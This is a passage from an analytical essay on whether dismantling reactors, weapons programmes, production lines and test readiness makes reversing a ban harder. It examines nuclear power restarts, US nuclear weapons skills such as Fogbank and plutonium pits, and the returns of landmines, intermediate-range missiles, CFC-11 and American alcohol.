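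The American figures also cast some doubt on the German ones. Three Mile Island 1 has a capacity of about 835 megawatts, so Constellation's estimate comes to roughly $1,900 a kilowatt. Radiant's estimate for Neckarwestheim 2 is about €1,300 ($1,400) a kilowatt, even though workers there are already removing the main cooling circuit. Neckarwestheim 2 is larger, which should make it somewhat cheaper per kilowatt, and the two budgets may not cover the same things. Still, a partly dismantled reactor is unlikely to cost a quarter less to restart than an intact one, so Radiant's estimate is probably too low.

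### Did the timing decide it?

The table orders the cases by the state of the reactors when a government or owner tried to change course. For Germany after 2023, it uses their state when leading politicians called for a change of course.

| Case | State of the reactors | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2010 | Running | Longer lives, until Fukushima |
| Belgium's two newest, 2022 | Running | Operation extended to 2035 |
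| Sweden, 2010 and 2023 | Mostly running | Parliament allowed new reactors |
| Three American plants, 2022–2025 | Closed, main components in place | Owners began restart projects |
| Belgium's five oldest, 2025–2026 | Closed or about to close | Dismantling halted, purchase under negotiation |
| Germany, after 2023 | Closed, dismantling under way | Dismantling continues |
| Italy, before 2011 and again now | Closed for about two decades or more | Plans for new reactors only |

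Spain may soon change course. Its plan to close its reactors was still in force when conservative parties that support nuclear power won the general election in late November 2026, according to Heatmap News' *Europe's Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026). Energy was not the main issue, but the reactors still supply about a fifth of the country's electricity, so the new government could keep them running without rebuilding anything.

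These cases are consistent with dismantling making a return harder. Governments kept operating reactors open with a new law or contract. Restarting closed reactors that were still intact required a billion dollars or more and several years. No owner in the table has restarted a reactor after removing its main cooling circuit.

It is much less clear that the state of the reactors decided the outcome. DW notes that two-thirds of Germans surveyed around the time of the final closures wanted the reactors to run longer, so public opinion had turned while they were still intact. They closed because the parties in power did not share that view. German operators also lack the large customers and federal loans that the American owners had. As with Japan's whaling fleet, cause and effect are hard to separate, because governments that want reactors back preserve them.

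A stronger test would need a government that wanted to restart a partly dismantled reactor, had the votes to change the law and paid for an independent estimate of the cost. Belgium could provide such a test if its government buys the country's nuclear fleet. The government would then have to find out what it would cost to restart Doel 3, which closed in 2022, and Tihange 2, which closed in early 2023.

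## Can the skill to build and test nuclear weapons be lost?

Engineers can inspect a half-dismantled reactor and estimate the cost of repairing it, but lost skill is harder to assess because often nobody knows what is missing until someone tries to do the work again. American nuclear weapons laboratories had this problem with plutonium cores and a warhead material called Fogbank, both of which the country had once made routinely. Relearning took years and, for the cores, has cost billions of dollars, but the government has paid. The United States has also let its ability to test nuclear weapons decline since its last test in 1992, though this has probably done less to prevent new tests than politics and the success of computer simulation.

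### The case that nuclear weapons could be "uninvented"

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that physics is only part of what a bomb-maker needs. They were replying to the common claim that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented because the physics is in every university library. MacKenzie (1996) reprinted the argument with its evidence in *Knowing Machines*.

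Written knowledge that exists in many copies will survive almost anything, but tacit knowledge can die out with the people who hold it, and relearning it might take as long as learning it the first time. If making nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge, even a country with complete records would have to reinvent much of the craft after a long enough break, perhaps two generations.

MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the weapons laboratories, mostly at Los Alamos and Livermore. The designers described their computer models as approximations and said they knew only from experience when to trust the results. A new designer took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully, working beside senior colleagues. One man tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook, but gave up. Few people had this training. One interviewee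 thought the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, and another thought it had about seventy.

The factories relied on judgement too. Parts arrived with small nicks and scratches, and throwing them all away was too expensive, so the factories asked the weapon designers which flaws mattered. At Livermore in the late 1980s, designers answered 150 to 200 of these questions a month for each weapon system.

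Many of these witnesses had a motive to exaggerate, because they opposed a ban on testing and the claim that computers could not replace experience helped their case. But the minority who favoured a ban also thought tacit knowledge mattered, and so did the laboratories' computing specialists, who might have been expected to defend the computer models.

### Countries that had instructions

Later nuclear programmes provide a check that doesn't rely on designers' accounts of themselves. If written instructions were enough to build a bomb, a country that had them should have built one much faster than the Americans did.

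| Country | Work began | First test | Help from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | None existed |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | A detailed description from a spy |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | More than 20 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | None known on weapon design |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | Soviet training and plant designs, but little on weapons |

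The Soviet team decided to copy the American bomb because that seemed safest, and Stalin gave the work enormous priority. Building the copy still took slightly longer than building the original. The team's leader, Yuli Khariton, recalled that Soviet scientists had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments. When he first asked for 70 people, officials wondered why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number.

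British scientists had worked in most parts of Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the American effort. An early plan was for a research establishment of fewer than 400 staff to work on both reactors and weapons. By the start of 1952, the British programme employed more than 5,000 people, not counting industrial workers, with over 1,000 of them on weapons.

Later cases look similar, though less is known about them. American officials have said that China gave Pakistan a tested design and that Pakistan still needed several years to master it. Iraq bought much of the equipment it wanted and searched the literature thoroughly, but it still had no weapon after about fifteen years, partly because Israel had bombed its reactor and partly because it lacked skilled people. Western governments later paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian work because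 they feared that such programmes would hire them.

This record is weaker evidence for the argument than it first seems. Every country in the table also had to build plants to make bomb material, and MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that nobody can tell how long the weapons work alone would have taken. Few countries could match American wartime spending, so some of the later programmes may have been slow because they had less money. The first tests by the later nuclear states also all seem to have worked, which is surprising if the craft is so hard to learn without a teacher. By contrast, Livermore's first two tests fizzled even though it had access to all of Los Alamos's records, but it had deliberately tried something new instead of copying.

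Hydrogen bombs are a further exception. Of the four countries that moved from atomic to hydrogen bombs after the United States, three took less time to do so than the United States had. Tacit knowledge may therefore matter most for a country's first weapon.

MacKenzie and Spinardi claim only that rebuilding nuclear weapons after a long break would have some of the characteristics of reinvention. They compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows things down without stopping them. A country that started again would know that the task was possible, which the first builders did not. It could recruit people from nuclear power and conventional arms industries, whose skills overlap with those of weapons work. It might also settle for a crude weapon that needed less skill, though experts disagree about whether that would work. If the country had to make new bomb material, inspectors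 might discover the effort before it succeeded.

### A bomb on paper

The best-known evidence on the other side is an experiment that Livermore ran between 1964 and 1967 to learn how easily one more country, the "Nth country", could design a bomb. The laboratory asked physicists with recent doctorates and no weapons experience to design one using only public information. Its experts judged the resulting design credible.

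The Nth Country Experiment is strong evidence that competent physicists can design a weapon on paper without an apprenticeship, but much weaker evidence about whether they could build one. The physicists never had to make bomb material, machine a part or find out why a part had failed. When they needed an experiment, they described it in writing, and experienced laboratory staff told them what the result would have been. A new programme would have to run those experiments itself, and practical work of this kind caused most of the delay in the Soviet and British programmes. An American official said of Pakistan that having a "cookbook design doesn't mean that you can make a cake".

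Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists what a country would need besides the will to build a bomb, including bomb material, money, specialists in several fields, and institutions that can manage a large construction project. A bomb design on paper supplies none of these. The design would probably be the easiest part for a completely disarmed country to recover.

Benjamin Sims, a sociologist who has worked at Los Alamos, raises a different objection. He treats tacit knowledge as something people build, and can rebuild, by working together, as the designers of a part do with the staff who make it. If so, whether these groups still work together matters more than whether a particular expert has retired. A laboratory that has lost one skill could recover it by giving people the job again, as long as the rest of the organisation remained. This fits the car factory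 described earlier, where a new shift quickly matched the old one.

Sims's account makes partial losses of skill look less serious and complete disarmament look more serious. After one production line closes, the organisation that remains can relearn the work, but closing the laboratories would also break up working relationships. The United States has closed production lines but never its weapons laboratories.

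### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead that American submarines carry. The government stopped making Fogbank around the end of the 1980s and later closed the plant. It needed more Fogbank when it decided to refurbish the warheads.

The job fell to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's warheads. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2009 that the NNSA had kept few records of how Fogbank was made and that almost all the staff who knew had retired or left. The NNSA had recognised the risk early and made a plan, but did not carry it out properly. This caused a delay of at least a year and added $69 million in costs.

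Los Alamos later explained that part of the difficulty came from using a purer ingredient. The new plant followed the old process, but the product was not right, and investigators eventually found that an impurity in the old ingredient had been essential. The original workers had not known this, so they couldn't have written it down or taught it to anyone.

Fogbank therefore passes the tests of decay and cost, and it is one of the few cases where the cost of lost knowledge has been estimated, thanks to the GAO's figures. The $69 million was a small sum, less than 2% of what the government initially spent each year on maintaining its weapons without testing them. The NNSA still had a working laboratory, samples of the old material and a warhead programme that nobody proposed to cancel. The loss delayed the refurbishment but did not change the decision to go ahead.

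### Plutonium cores

The loss of pit production was much larger. A pit is the plutonium core of a modern nuclear weapon. The Rocky Flats plant near Denver made more than a thousand a year at its peak. Production stopped in 1989 after the FBI raided the plant over environmental crimes, and it never resumed there.

Los Alamos had its own plutonium facility and was supposed to keep some production capacity. It made a small number of pits from 2007, then stopped again. Working with plutonium also requires specialists who prevent accidental chain reactions. In 2011, workers at Los Alamos placed too many plutonium rods together for a photograph. The incident led to the resignation of safety specialists and a shutdown that lasted several years, according to Spaulding and Asplund (2026) in *The US government’s dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*. In October 2024, 35 years after the raid,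 the NNSA accepted the first pit for its new production programme.

The law now requires the NNSA to build up to 80 pits a year, which Los Alamos alone cannot make. The agency is therefore converting an unfinished factory at its Savannah River site in South Carolina, which was originally meant to support disarmament by turning surplus weapons plutonium into reactor fuel. In October 2026 the NNSA budgeted $23.5 billion for the main building alone, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026). That is about 340 times the extra cost of Fogbank. The whole programme still has no integrated estimate of its cost and schedule.

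Most of this money pays for a factory rather than for relearning, and a modern plutonium factory has to meet safety and environmental standards that Rocky Flats did not. As with the reactor at Flamanville, lost skill, stricter rules and poor planning all add to the cost of restarting, and nobody has worked out how much each contributes.

The cost has delayed the return of pit production at least once. In 2012 the Obama administration postponed a new plutonium laboratory at Los Alamos, and later dropped it, after the estimated cost had grown to several billion dollars. This nearly meets the decision test, since officials had wanted the laboratory but put it off when they saw the price. They could wait because the existing pits were still good. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, concluded in 2006 that most pits would last at least 100 years, and those in the stockpile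 are now between about 37 and 48 years old. In 2019 JASON nevertheless urged the government to restore production "as expeditiously as possible", and it repeated the recommendation with less urgency in its latest study, from 2025.

So the high cost delayed a return to pit production only while the need was weak. When Congress became worried about ageing pits and competition with Russia and China, it chose to pay. Spaulding and Asplund, who oppose the acceleration, think the latest JASON study does not justify 80 pits a year, let alone 205. Horwath (2026), in *Santa Fe nonprofit sues Trump administration over withheld plutonium pit study*, reports that campaigners in New Mexico sued in August 2026 for the release of another government study of the programme. They and the NNSA disagree about whether the country needs the pits, but neither side expects the loss of Rocky Flats to prevent the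 country from making them.

### How the laboratories learned to do without tests

The United States carried out its last nuclear test in September 1992. Congress then imposed a temporary halt, and every president since has extended it. In 1996 the country signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which would forbid all nuclear explosions, but the Senate has never ratified it. The halt is therefore still a moratorium rather than a permanent legal ban.

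The US weapons laboratories gave up testing in exchange for continued funding. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?* describes a tense meeting between officials and the laboratory directors, at which one director offered to keep the weapons reliable without tests if the laboratories received the same resources as before. The resulting programme, stockpile stewardship, began with $4.5 billion a year and has grown to more than $8 billion. It paid for the world's most powerful laser, at Livermore, and for other large machines that let scientists study parts of a weapon's behaviour without a nuclear explosion. Scientists use supercomputers to combine these results with data from the country's 1,054 past nuclear tests.

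Stewardship gave the laboratories new equipment and secure budgets, so they had less reason to campaign for tests. This made the moratorium unusual, because a ban usually takes money away from the people with the most reason to oppose it. Stewardship also kept weapons scientists working on closely related problems.

MacKenzie and Spinardi worried that such a system would slowly lose the judgement it depended on. During an earlier testing moratorium, from 1958 to 1961, older designers left and the younger ones trusted their computer models more and more. When testing resumed, an underground test showed that the models had severely underestimated one effect of ageing, which cast doubt on many weapons in the stockpile. At a discussion in 1993, Los Alamos veterans predicted that plenty of people would be willing to approve untested weapons. One suggested that if the country could not test weapons,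 it should consider giving up its ability to design them.

More than thirty years later, that has not happened. Each year the heads of the laboratories assess whether any problem requires a test, and so far none has. Today's models are far better than those of 1961, and scientists say they understand the effect that caused the trouble then. But a designer who joined a laboratory at 25 in the last year of testing is now 59, and soon no working designer will have seen one of their own predictions fail in a nuclear test.

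If skill does decay in this way, testing would become harder, but the decay could also weaken the moratorium by making the government more eager to test. Designers who lost confidence in the weapons would have a reason to ask for a test, just as the fear of losing expertise was a reason for EDF to build Flamanville.

### Readiness on paper

American presidents have also promised to keep the country able to resume testing. Official plans have given readiness times of 6 to 10 months for a simple test with few instruments and some of the usual procedures waived, 24 to 36 months for a fully instrumented test of an existing weapon, and about 60 months for a test to develop a new capability.

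US readiness to test nuclear weapons has declined under a moratorium, which might be expected to preserve capacity better than a permanent ban. The teams that drilled the shafts, placed the instruments and fired the devices have dispersed, along with much of their equipment. John Hopkins, a former head of testing at Los Alamos, wrote in 2016 that the country had essentially no readiness left and would have to reinvent the process. According to CSIS's *Can the United States Immediately Return to Nuclear Testing?*, the NNSA has not asked for separate money for test readiness since 2010, even though it was still required to be able to test within 36 months. The agency had little reason to maintain readiness, because nobody expected to need a test and the money would have competed with funding for simulation.

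Some useful capacity survives because permitted work requires it. Staff at the Nevada site still carry out subcritical experiments, which use plutonium but do not produce a self-sustaining chain reaction. They can therefore still handle nuclear material and instruments underground, though nobody there has combined these skills in a full test for 34 years. The agency's readiness times are best treated as estimates, since it has had no occasion to check them.

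### The order of October 2025

At the end of October 2025, President Trump wrote on social media that he had ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, and that the process would begin immediately. He named the wrong department, since the NNSA, part of the Department of Energy, is responsible for test readiness, and he did not say what kind of test he meant.

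Energy Secretary Chris Wright soon narrowed the testing plan, saying in a television interview on 2 November that the tests were "system tests" and "noncritical explosions", Fortune (2025) reported. Energy Department officials also took their case to the White House. CNN reported that the NNSA had prepared a memo describing how it already checked its weapons and how long a return to testing would take. One source said a test would need at least 36 months to yield useful data, and longer if opponents went to court. The government could "make the ground shake" sooner, but only as a political signal.

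Others also resisted the idea. Within days, members of Congress introduced bills to block new tests, according to the Arms Control Association, and a 2024 survey had found that 75% of Americans supported the global moratorium. The Energy Department told the White House that tests were unnecessary and would be counterproductive. Wright also told the Senate Armed Services Committee that explosive testing was not needed, according to the Office of Senator Jacky Rosen, whose state contains the test site.

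More than a year after the order, the United States has still not carried out a nuclear explosion. So far, the administration has responded to suspected Chinese tests with detection and diplomacy. On 30 September 2026 the NNSA set off a large underground blast in Nevada, using chemical explosives, to help the country detect small nuclear tests by others (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the blast with American allegations that China is testing in secret. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that in October the administration was also seeking an agreement with China to visit each other's nuclear sites.

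### What has held the moratorium in place?

The events of 2025 come closer to a decision test than anything in the history of whaling or German nuclear power. The president appeared to want to resume nuclear testing, officials told him how long it would take, and no nuclear test followed. A 36-month wait from October 2025 would end in October 2028, less than three months before the end of his term, and one lawsuit could delay the test into the next presidency. A president who didn't expect the test to happen while he was in office would have less reason to insist on it.

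But the same officials said the tests were unnecessary and would be counterproductive, and there is no public evidence that the delay influenced the White House more than those arguments did. The president may not even have wanted a nuclear explosion. He may have been responding to Russia's recent trials of new missiles and torpedoes, or seeking leverage before his meeting in Asia.

The timing also suggests that lost readiness is not the main reason the government has not tested. If the official figures are right, an order for a simple test in October 2025 could have produced an explosion by the end of August 2026. Such a test would have told scientists little, but it could still have sent a signal to Russia and China. The government appears to have been able to send that signal and has not done so. Hopkins would doubt that it could have met the timetable, but the lack of a test is not the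 result of a failed attempt.

The reasons against testing would have applied even if the drilling crews had been ready. Simulation has so far been good enough for the annual assessments. New American tests would also free other countries to test, and China, which has conducted only 47 tests, would learn more from new ones than the United States would. For most of the moratorium, these reasons were strong enough that no president asked for a test, and readiness decayed as a result.

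Lost readiness has therefore probably been a minor restraint. It removed the option of a quick and scientifically useful test, and it gave officials one more argument against testing when a president raised the subject, which could matter in a close decision. But if an annual assessment ever found a fault that simulation could not resolve, the government would probably pay to rebuild what it had lost, as it did with Fogbank and the pits.

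## Which bans gave way even though production had been shut down?

Anti-personnel mines, intermediate-range missiles, the ozone-destroying gas CFC-11 and alcohol in the United States have come back, or are coming back, after bans that closed production lines and in some cases led to the destruction of existing products. Closely related work had stayed legal, so nobody had to rebuild a whole industry from nothing.

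### Anti-personnel mines

The 1997 Ottawa Convention forbids its members to make, store, use or transfer mines that explode when a person steps on them or trips a wire. In 2025 five members that border Russia announced they were leaving. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson 2026) calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. The dates in the table come from *Landmine Monitor 2025* (ICBL-CMC 2025), the yearbook of the campaign against landmines.

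| Country | Gave notice | Left the treaty | Plans for production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | None announced, but a future option |
| Latvia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | None announced, but officials say they could start quickly |
| Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Intended to start in 2026 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | One million mines, with production starting by 2028 |
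| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Millions of mines, with no start date announced |

Finland finished destroying more than a million mines in August 2015, and Poland did the same in April 2016, according to ReliefWeb. Poland had stopped making them long before the treaty. It told the United Nations in 1995 that production had ended in the mid-1980s, according to a Reuters report, Erling (2025), *Exclusive-Poland to start producing anti-personnel mines to lay along eastern border*. Poland is therefore trying to resume production after about forty years.

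The treaty does not cover anti-vehicle mines, as Delval and Rogers (2025) point out in *Legality and Reality*, and the Polish state company Belma kept making permitted types of mines, about 100,000 a year by 2025. In 2026 Belma won a contract for scatterable anti-tank mines worth at least 600 million zloty and up to 3.4 billion ($939 million), according to UNITED24 Media's *Poland Signs $939M Mine Deal to Counter Potential Russian Incursion*. Belma's chief executive told Geekweek Interia, in *Miny przeciwpiechotne wracają*, that the company had increased its anti-tank capacity 35-fold and made its own components, while most of its rivals bought theirs abroad. He was competing for an order at the time, so he had a reason to overstate Belma's capacity, but the anti-tank contract shows that the company has a working business to expand. The Finnish army's inspector of engineers said that about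 six companies in Finland could make anti-personnel mines.

Leaving the treaty took less than a year from the first announcements, but production is taking longer. The Kyiv Independent's *Lithuania, Finland pivot to landmine production* (2025) reported that both countries had planned to start in 2026. By October 2026 Finland had signed no contracts. It hoped to sign them by the end of 2027, start production by 2028 and receive the full order in the 2030s, according to Militarnyi's *Finland to Purchase One Million Domestic Anti-Personnel Mines for €100 Million* (2026). Polskie Radio's *Poland to resume anti-personnel mine production* (2026) reported that Poland's defence ministry had already identified manufacturers when the country left the treaty. In July the ministry was still consulting companies about buying well over ten million mines, and in late November Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten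 des Verbots* (2026) still described production in both Finland and Poland as planned.

These delays look more like ordinary procurement than lost skill. Finland wants simple, cheap, easy-to-use mines and had not yet invited bids. Its prime minister had also said that the country faced no immediate military threat, so it could take its time. Ukraine, which is at war, has moved much faster. It destroyed more than 3.4 million mines between 1999 and 2020, though it kept a similar number. ICBL-CMC now reports that Ukrainian units are producing improvised mines for drones to drop, including 3D-printed ones. In March 2024 a seller was advertising simple mines at about $2.50 each in orders of a thousand, though the price may not have included the explosive.

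Finland expects to pay €100 million, or €100 a mine, for the mines and any new production lines, so reversing the shutdown alone must cost less.

Production capacity seems to have had little to do with the decisions to leave the mine ban treaty. The Finnish Defence Forces said in 2022 that they did not consider anti-personnel mines a critical capability. Latvia's armed forces advised against withdrawal in January 2024, and Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee that December that his country did not need to leave. All three governments left anyway. Finland's main reason was a new assessment of Russian strategy and tactics after the war in Ukraine began, according to *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, a study by Sweden's defence research agency, FOI. Politicians had changed their minds about wanting the weapon, and the factories were ready enough that nobody treated production as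 an obstacle.

### Intermediate-range missiles

In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the United States had destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846, along with their launchers. The American missiles included the Pershing II ballistic missile and the Gryphon, the Air Force's truck-launched version of the Tomahawk cruise missile.

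The treaty did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft, so the US Navy kept its own Tomahawks and improved them for three decades. It also developed a standard launcher, the Mk 41, for its warships.

The treaty ended on 2 August 2019, and the United States flew a ground-launched cruise missile on 18 August. The Defense Department said only that the missile left a mobile ground launcher and hit a target more than 500 kilometres away (*DoD Conducts Ground Launch Cruise Missile Test*, republished by DSIAC, 2019). Dahlgren (2019), in *US Conducts Post-INF Ground-Launched Missile Test*, identifies the missile as a Tomahawk and the launcher as an Mk 41. Rogoway (2019), in *Let’s Talk About The Post-INF Treaty U.S. Test Of A Ground-Launched Tomahawk*, found nothing to suggest that the missile differed from those already on American ships.

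The 16-day interval makes the return look faster than it was. Pentagon officials had announced the test in March, as DW's *US tests first cruise missile after treaty pullout* notes, and Rogoway cites reports from the same month that work on components was starting. A single test flight also did not give the Army a weapon it could use. At the end of 2022, the US Army received its first battery of Typhon, a truck-drawn system that fires Tomahawks and another naval missile from a launcher derived from the Mk 41. It sent a Typhon battery to the Philippines in April 2024 and another to Japan for an exercise in September 2025. The full return therefore took three to five years.

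The Army's first Typhon contract with Lockheed Martin, in 2020, was worth about $339 million, a small sum by military standards, and most of the technology already existed. The United States had no naval equivalent of the Pershing II to adapt for use on land. Its new long-range ground-launched weapon, the hypersonic Dark Eagle, missed its 2023 target for entering service. But Dark Eagle is a much more ambitious design than the Pershing II, so the delay is weak evidence of how much skill the country lost because of the treaty.

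Russia had returned to banned missiles earlier, while the treaty was still in force. In 2014 the United States publicly accused it of testing one, the 9M729 cruise missile, which NATO calls the SSC-8. The Kremlin denied this. The treaty allowed both sides to test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. American intelligence officials later said Russia used this exception to fly the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres, then flew the same missile a shorter distance from a mobile launcher. Together the tests gave Russia a mobile missile of the forbidden range. Rogoway thinks the missile probably shares some of its design with the Kalibr, which Russian ships carry.

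Both countries have since gone further. Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024, and in August 2025 it dropped its self-imposed moratorium on deploying such missiles. The American government said it left the treaty because Russia had violated it, and its defence secretary also wanted missiles in Asia to counter China. Having scrapped its old missiles does not seem to have made either government hesitate.

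### CFC-11

CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers used mainly to form the bubbles in insulating foam, destroys ozone in the upper atmosphere. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, required richer countries to stop producing it by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. China stopped its legal production in 2007. The treaty's fund had promised Chinese producers $150 million to close their CFC plants and dismantle the equipment.

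Most of what a producer needs to make CFC-11 remained in legal use. Factories make it from carbon tetrachloride and hydrogen fluoride. Carbon tetrachloride is an unavoidable by-product of making certain solvents, and companies may use it as a raw material for other chemicals. Plants that make HCFC-22, a refrigerant with a later phase-out date, use similar equipment. Foam factories had also stayed in business using substitute gases, so CFC-11 still had potential customers.

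Atmospheric measurements suggested that CFC-11 production had resumed. CFC-11 stays in the air for about fifty years, so its concentration should have fallen steadily once production stopped. Stephen Montzka and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the decline slowed by about half after 2012. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres grew at the same time, which pointed to a new source in the north. They estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, though a change in atmospheric circulation could have accounted for up to half of that. Old foam also leaks CFC-11, but it would have had to start leaking much faster to explain the rest, so new production was more likely.

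In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019), Matthew Rigby, Sunyoung Park and colleagues traced at least 40% to 60% of the global increase to eastern China. Remote stations could not show which country was responsible, so they used stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, where concentrations rise briefly when the wind carries polluted air from the mainland. They combined these spikes with models of the winds to work out where the gas had come from. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, and most of that increase came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The source of the rest of the global increase is uncertain, because large parts of the world have no suitable stations nearby.

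Investigators found users of CFC-11 more easily than producers. In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese companies in ten provinces had admitted using the gas in foam. Chinese inspectors found some illegal production, but far too little to explain the measurements. An expert panel under the Montreal Protocol concluded in 2019 that the gas had most likely come from small, crude workshops, spare capacity in existing plants such as those making HCFC-22, or both.

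Production therefore came back within about six years of China's official closure. The producers may have waited for demand, so this doesn't show how long a restart takes. Foam makers' main substitute, HCFC-141b, cost more than CFC-11, and China began limiting the supply of HCFC-141b in 2013. Nobody has published what the illegal producers spent on equipment. If small workshops were making the gas, they cannot have spent much, because they had to recover the money before inspectors found them.

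Unlike the treaties on mines and missiles, this ban then recovered. China increased its inspections and supervised the plants that produce carbon tetrachloride more closely. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park et al., 2021) found that by 2019 the region's annual CFC-11 emissions had fallen by about 10,000 tonnes, to or below their level before 2013. Illegal production may still have left up to 112,000 tonnes of CFC-11 in foam and other products, from which it will leak over decades. The solvent and refrigerant plants were still running when emissions fell, so detection and enforcement restored the ban without any further loss of capacity.

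### American alcohol

National Prohibition began in January 1920 and shut down a large legal industry by forbidding Americans to make, sell or transport alcoholic drinks. According to the historian Jack Blocker's *Did Prohibition Really Work?* (2006), about 1,300 breweries made full-strength beer in 1916 and none did ten years later. The number of distilleries fell by 85%, and most of those left made industrial alcohol. The number of wineries fell from 318 in 1914 to 27 in 1925.

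During Prohibition, many breweries kept their equipment running by making near-beer, which could contain no more than 0.5 per cent alcohol. They often brewed ordinary beer and then removed the alcohol, so their brewers kept practising almost all of their work. Others sold malt syrup, ice cream or soft drinks. Doctors could prescribe whiskey, and the government licensed a handful of companies to bottle and sell it from existing stocks. When the stocks ran low in 1929, the government let some distillers start up again. Wineries survived by making wine for religious services, and grape growers did well because households could legally ferment fruit juice at home.

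Beer returned fastest. In March 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt signed a law allowing beer of 3.2% alcohol, and breweries began selling it on 7 April, eight months before the states finished ratifying full repeal. Breweries that had been making near-beer could start quickly because they mostly just had to stop removing the alcohol. The industry as a whole took longer to recover, according to figures compiled by the economic historian Martin Stack.

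| Year | Breweries | Beer produced (million barrels) |
|---|---|---|
| 1915 | 1,345 | 60 |
| 1934 | 756 | 38 |
| 1940 | 684 | 55 |
| 1945 | 468 | 87 |

Beer production did not pass its 1915 level until the early 1940s. Lost capacity explains only part of the delay, because Americans also had less money to spend on drink during the Depression and some states stayed dry after repeal. The number of breweries never recovered, but it had already been falling before Prohibition as large firms with refrigerated railway cars displaced local ones.

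Spirits and wine took longer to recover. Distillers can make whiskey in days but must age it for years, so in the mid-1930s companies sold young whiskey and blends, and imported whiskey from Canada and Scotland. Many winemakers had left the trade, and growers had replanted vineyards with tough-skinned grapes that survived long train journeys to home winemakers but made poor wine. Sweet fortified wines outsold table wines until the late 1960s. That was partly because tastes had changed, but winemaking is probably the clearest example of a lasting loss of skill in the four cases.

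Nobody has produced a good estimate of what the return of legal alcohol production cost. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, a study of whether technologies leap ahead when a ban ends, found no comparable figures for the cost of making alcoholic drinks before and after Prohibition. It found that Americans drank less after repeal than before the ban, which gives no sign that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. The consumption estimates come from the economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel (1991), who estimated illegal drinking from alcohol-related deaths and arrests. Consumption fell to about 30% of its earlier level at first, then climbed to 60–70% within several years. It barely changed when alcohol became legal again, so the old producers were partly taking over a market that bootleggers had been supplying.

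Prohibition also weakens the idea that destroying an industry removes the lobby for repeal. Brewers and distillers had lost most of their money and influence by the late 1920s. Wealthy people from other industries, such as the chemical manufacturer Pierre du Pont, led and financed much of the campaign for repeal instead. They disliked federal interference and hoped that alcohol taxes would allow lower income taxes. During the Depression, the promise of jobs and revenue persuaded many others. A ban can create new opponents if it makes life worse for people outside the industry.

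### What the four cases share

Demand was strong in each case, and dual-use capacity made it cheap to meet. The foam makers wanted a cheaper gas, millions of Americans had never stopped drinking, and the governments that wanted mines and missiles felt threatened. All of them could draw on equipment and people that had stayed busy with permitted work, as Norway's whalers did with their fishing boats. The cases therefore only partly pass the decay test. Where something had decayed, the cost of replacing it did not stop anyone who wanted to resume.

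Lost capacity still affected how quickly products returned. Beer came back faster than table wine, and the Tomahawk faster than a successor to the Pershing II. In both pairs, the faster product had a close relative that stayed legal throughout the ban. The comparison is only suggestive, because ageing, changed tastes and more ambitious designs also slowed the other two.

This section covers only bans that gave way, so its four cases cannot show how often bans do. A ban can hold even where dual-use capacity remains. According to DevelopmentAid's *UN report warns of persistent anti-personnel mine use and urges treaty adherence* (2026), 162 countries were still in the mine treaty in June 2026. Several of them have large arms industries. Rigby and colleagues found no significant increase in CFC-11 emissions from other regions where they had data, although factories in many countries handle the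 same feedstocks. Civilian chemical plants have also kept running throughout the ban on chemical weapons.

Norway is the closest comparison to Finland. It also borders Russia and has much the same industrial capacity, as it is home to Nammo, an ammunition maker whose Finnish branch has expressed interest in producing the new mines. Yet according to Erling, Norway is the only European country bordering Russia that has not announced plans to leave the treaty. Its decision to stay must therefore rest mainly on politics.

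## Can a treaty dismantle capacity on purpose?

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires its members to destroy their chemical weapons factories as well as the weapons, and they have destroyed or converted every factory they declared. But the convention also protects the ordinary chemical industry, which keeps many of the same skills in use. The convention has no plan for the people who ran the weapons factories. Western governments tried to find new work for Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s, but many of those they paid stayed in the same institutes.

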